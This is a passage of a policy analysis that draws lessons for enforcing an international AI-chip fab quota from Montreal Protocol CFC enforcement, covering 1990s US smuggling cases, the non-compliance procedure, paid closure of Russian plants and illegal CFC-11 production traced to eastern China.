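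Governments report their own production, imports and exports every year, and no international inspectors routinely visit the plants. A 1997 amendment required licences for imports and exports, including used and recycled chemicals. Officials can then compare what one country says it shipped with what another says it received, but licences don't help them find a secret plant that sells its CFCs domestically.

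The treaty also restricts CFC trade with countries outside it, starting with a ban on imports from those countries in 1990. This gave governments a strong reason to join. Taiwan, which couldn't join, followed the developed countries' timetable anyway, partly to avoid the restrictions. A similar rule should work even better for chips, because a fab outside the agreement would lose its supply of lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. But the rule would apply only to countries that stay out, so it wouldn't address cheating by members.

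### Smuggling in the 1990s

The United States stopped making CFCs for domestic use at the end of 1995, when millions of car air conditioners still needed CFC-12. It had taxed CFCs since 1990, and the rate reached $5.80 a pound in 1996. Tight supply and the tax created a black market, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Miami Grand Jury Indicts Smugglers of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* (1994).

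The Minnesota Daily reported in 1997 that a pound of CFCs cost less than $2 in India or Mexico, where production was still legal, but $13 to $20 on the American black market. The smuggler's equivalent of the scarcity rent r was therefore $11 to $18 a pound before transport and bribes. The tax was a third to a half of that, so scarcity probably explains much of the price difference.

Officials estimated that smugglers brought in 20 million pounds of CFCs in 1996, or about 9,000 tonnes. Officials had confiscated only 1.5 million pounds by then, and the Inter Press Service gives a similar figure of 680 tons over three years. If smugglers had brought in as much in each of those three years as in 1996, customs officers would have caught about 2.5 percent of it. Seizure would then have cost smugglers at most 50 cents per pound on average. To deter smuggling by seizure alone, officers would have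 had to catch 85 to 90 percent.

Many schemes exploited exemptions from the limits. Legal imports into the United States were eventually restricted mostly to used CFCs, so smugglers labelled new ones as recycled. Others declared that their cylinders were only passing through the country. Inter Press Service describes containers that arrived in Miami tagged for New York and onward export, but went to local warehouses. By January 1997, smugglers were moving from Miami to the Mexican border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*.

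Importers needed allowances to cover the CFCs they brought in, and re-exporting the CFCs restored those allowances. In the largest of these cases, prosecutors accused a Miami company, Refrigeration U.S.A., of filing false shipping papers to show that it had re-exported CFC-12 that it sold in the United States, the U.S. Department of Justice said. The indictment covered more than 4,000 tons and $22 million of unpaid tax, according to the EPA's *Freon Tax Fraud Scheme Leads to Indictment of Four in Miami* (1996). A quota authority that let a fab replace scrapped or returned chips would be open to the same fraud unless it had seen the old chips destroyed.

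### Prosecutions and the decline of the black market

The first known indictment for CFC smuggling under the US Clean Air Act concerned 100 tons. Later cases were larger. Bruce Burrell, who was extradited to the United States, admitted conspiring to import more than 19,000 cylinders of 30 pounds each (EPA, *Freon Smuggler Pleads Guilty*, 1996). The EPA reported that Aurelio Vigna and his son, who had smuggled CFC-12 between 1992 and 1994, received prison sentences of two years and 18 months and had to pay $750,000 between them.

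Some penalties came very late. In the summer of 2007, Jorge Murrillo smuggled about 310 tonnes of HCFC-22, a less damaging refrigerant that the Protocol also limits. Prosecutors indicted him in 2012, but he lived abroad until his arrest in Miami in May 2022, according to ACHR News. He received 15 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, *Former Miami Resident Sentenced for Smuggling Illegal Refrigerant from China to U.S.*). At the 15 percent discount rate used earlier, a penalty 15 years away has about a tenth of the deterrent value of an immediate one.

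The authorities also put pressure on buyers. The US government flyer *Black Market CFCs/HCFCs and You* explained that knowingly buying or possessing smuggled CFCs was a crime, and that dealers had to be able to show how they had checked their supplies. A chip registry would put similar pressure on buyers.

Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of enforcement from the effect of falling demand. Seizures in Miami became rare, but customs officials told Inter Press Service that smugglers might have changed their routes. Prosecutors were still charging new groups in 2001, including five men accused of using shell companies to import hundreds of tons from Russia, China and Canada (ACHR News' *Five Charged With Illegal Importation, Sale of CFCs* (2001)). Carmakers had switched to another refrigerant by the mid-1990s, so demand for CFC-12 fell as old cars were scrapped. Foreign plants also closed,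 which cut off supplies. These two changes probably mattered more in the long run than customs seizures, which intercepted little of the trade.

### The non-compliance procedure

Smuggling cases concern people and companies, but when a country itself exceeds a limit, the parties follow a separate procedure. A government can report itself, another government can refer it, or the Secretariat can raise a problem it finds in the annual data. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), a referral needs supporting information, and the Secretariat must send the referral to the accused country within two weeks.

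The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, ten parties elected by the others. It gathers information and makes recommendations to the annual Meeting of the Parties, which decides what to do (Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance Procedure*). A country involved in a case can't take part in drafting or adopting the recommendation. This rule avoids the veto problem in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. But the committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it.

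The committee usually asks for an action plan with yearly targets. In 2025, for example, Israel reported consuming 4.33 weighted tons of HCFCs in 2024, when its limit was 1.6. The committee noted that Israel was working on a plan but hadn't had time to submit it, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* sets out three levels of response to non-compliance: giving the country technical and financial help, issuing a caution, and suspending some of its rights under the treaty, including those on trade, technology transfer and funding. In practice, the parties have relied mainly on help and cautions. Losing the right to import would barely affect a country that makes its own chemicals, though it would hurt one that buys them abroad.

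This procedure would suit a fab that exceeded its quota because its yield was better than planned. It has no equivalent of the multipliers in the EU's fishing rules, so a government planning an undeclared run could treat the action plan as permission to delay compliance.

### Russia and the paid closure of plants

The procedure faced its first hard test in 1995, when Russia and several of its neighbours warned that they would miss the 1996 deadline. The committee treated the warning as a self-report. That December, despite Russia's objections, the parties linked financial aid to progress and restricted Russia's CFC exports.

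In 1992 Russia made about 10 percent of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals and was the main supplier to other former communist countries nearby, according to the Independent Evaluation Office of the Global Environment Facility (GEF). The GEF is an international fund that also helped countries such as Latvia and Lithuania stop using these chemicals.

In October 1998, ten donor countries promised $19 million to close the Russian plants, on top of $10 million from the GEF (edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*). The money went mainly to seven enterprises that could together produce about 140,000 tonnes a year, and Russia agreed to ban production from 20 December 2000 (edie's *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*). Donors paid the companies only after confirming that the plants had closed, and the World Bank planned to monitor them for another five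 years (edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*).

Russia finished closing its CFC plants almost five years late, but the closures were cheap. The Global Environment Facility puts their cost at $0.20 per kilogram, weighted by ozone damage, while a smuggler paid about $4.40 for a kilogram of CFCs abroad. The closures cost little because the legal market for CFCs was disappearing and anyone else was unlikely to pay the plants' owners more.

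### Illegal CFC-11 after 2010

The treaty's Multilateral Fund, which pays for compliance in developing countries, gave China about $150 million to close its CFC plants. In July 2007 China shut five of its six remaining CFC and halon plants, two and a half years before the deadline (Pick-upau's *A contribution to avert a global health catastrophe* (2007)). But someone was making CFC-11 again within a few years.

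The evidence came from measurements of CFC-11 at remote sites around the world, reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018). The gas's concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then about half as fast. In a simple atmospheric model, the slowdown corresponded to an extra 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes of emissions a year, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in air circulation could explain some of the slowdown, so the true increase in emissions may have been only half as large.

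Other measurements made an innocent explanation unlikely. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 percent, which pointed to a northern source. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall together with those of industrial gases from eastern Asia, which they hadn't done before 2013. Old foam and equipment also leak CFC-11, but Montzka and colleagues calculated that this could be the explanation only if the share leaking each year had doubled in 15 years, which they considered improbable.

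In 2019, a team led by Matthew Rigby traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Hebei and Shandong, using measurements from stations downwind in South Korea and Japan (Environmental Investigation Agency, *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*). The scientific panel that advises the parties later put the regional increase at 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 4,000 (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*). Nobody knows where the rest came from, because few regions have stations close enough to measure their emissions.

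The table gives approximate emissions before, during and after the episode.

| Period | World, tonnes a year | Eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | 54,000 | 7,000 |
| 2014–2017 | 70,000 | 15,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 | 5,000 |

The increase in emissions began in 2013, became public in May 2018 and was over by 2019. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unreported production added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes to emissions. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much gas the old foam would have leaked anyway. Foam in eastern China made with the illegal gas may still hold up to 112,000 tonnes.

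Even atmospheric measurements this good would miss a smaller offence. With an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag only increases above about 8,000 tonnes a year. That threshold is nearly as much as American officials thought smugglers were bringing in during 1996.

### What China and the parties did

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sent investigators to China soon after the 2018 paper and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among foam makers, because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities inspected the industry and closed some illegal plants. In November 2018, the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate but didn't suspend any of China's rights.

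By 2019, eastern China's emissions had fallen by 10,000 tonnes a year, about 60 percent of the global decline. The timing is consistent with exposure and the Chinese response having caused the fall, but some illegal producers may have stopped before the discovery became public. Chipperfield and colleagues report that emissions of CFC-12 in eastern China dropped suddenly around 2016, and those of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, around 2017. Montzka had already presented the slowdown at scientific conferences in 2016, though there is no sign that this influenced the producers.

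More recent measurements show that CFC-12 emissions from China have continued to fall. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen et al., 2026) interprets this as evidence of a successful phase-out.

The case shows that p can stay low for the producers even when the offence is obvious. Scientists were very likely to notice a large increase in the atmosphere, but they couldn't identify a company from atmospheric measurements, so proving and punishing the offence still depended on Chinese officials. China did act, perhaps because it had a reputation to protect and gained far less from cheap foam than a state might from undeclared chips.

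### How chips differ from CFCs

Undeclared chips leave no trace in the air, so a quota authority would have no equivalent of atmospheric monitoring, the only check that covers every CFC plant in the world, including unknown ones. Random audits of data centres and teardowns of chips on sale could partly replace it. They would have to work much faster, because atmospheric measurements took about five years to expose the covert production of CFC-11, and a buyer of undeclared chips could train a model within weeks.

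Outside monitoring also needs steady funding. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Two months later, the parties failed to agree on how to run additional monitoring stations or on new measures against illegal trade. They still can't explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for.

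Substitutes made CFC limits easier to enforce each year, because demand for CFCs fell as old equipment wore out. Nothing comparable would shrink demand for AI chips. Buyers can use older chips or more efficient software, but they would still pay for more computing power, so r could keep rising as long as the quota lasted.

The profit on each unit is also far larger for chips than for CFCs. To earn the $40,000 rent on one accelerator in the base example, a 1990s smuggler had to move between 75 and 120 cylinders of CFC-12. At the prices above, the entire American black market of 1996 would have earned smugglers $220 million to $360 million, less than a tenth of the profit from the base run. Customs officers missed nearly all of the bulky cylinders, so they would be very unlikely to find dies that fit in a briefcase. Enforcers of a chip quota therefore have to catch most cheating before the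 chips leave the packaging plant.

A fab quota has a major enforcement advantage over the CFC limits because few companies can make AI chips. A small workshop with the right chemicals can produce CFC-11, and when the authorities close it, another can open elsewhere. Inspectors can stay at every leading-edge fab, which would have been impractical for China's foam industry.

Paying for compliance would be harder with chips. The $29 million for Russia's seven enterprises is about one seven-hundredth of SMIC's equity. The $695 million that the parties agreed on in November 2026 for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029 would rent only about 17,000 accelerators. Donors could check fairly easily that a Russian plant had closed, but a fab under a quota stays open, and donors would have to pay it every year not to make chips it might be making anyway. Payments would make more sense for closing old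 fabs or for compensating toolmakers that lose sales. As in Russia, donors should pay only after inspectors have confirmed the result.

The Protocol doesn't limit CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use up as raw materials for other products, though countries must report them (Reimann, Western and Lickley 2026, *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*). Experts had assumed that about 0.5 percent of this production escaped into the air. The new projection is 3.6 percent, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the tropics and polar regions by 6 to 11 years (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery of the ozone layer*). Chipperfield and colleagues expect the illegal CFC-11 to delay global recovery by only 0.4 to 1.3 years. A legal exemption may thus do several times more damage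 than the worst known violation. A chip quota that exempted test wafers, research chips or accelerators for government use would need a separate ceiling for each.
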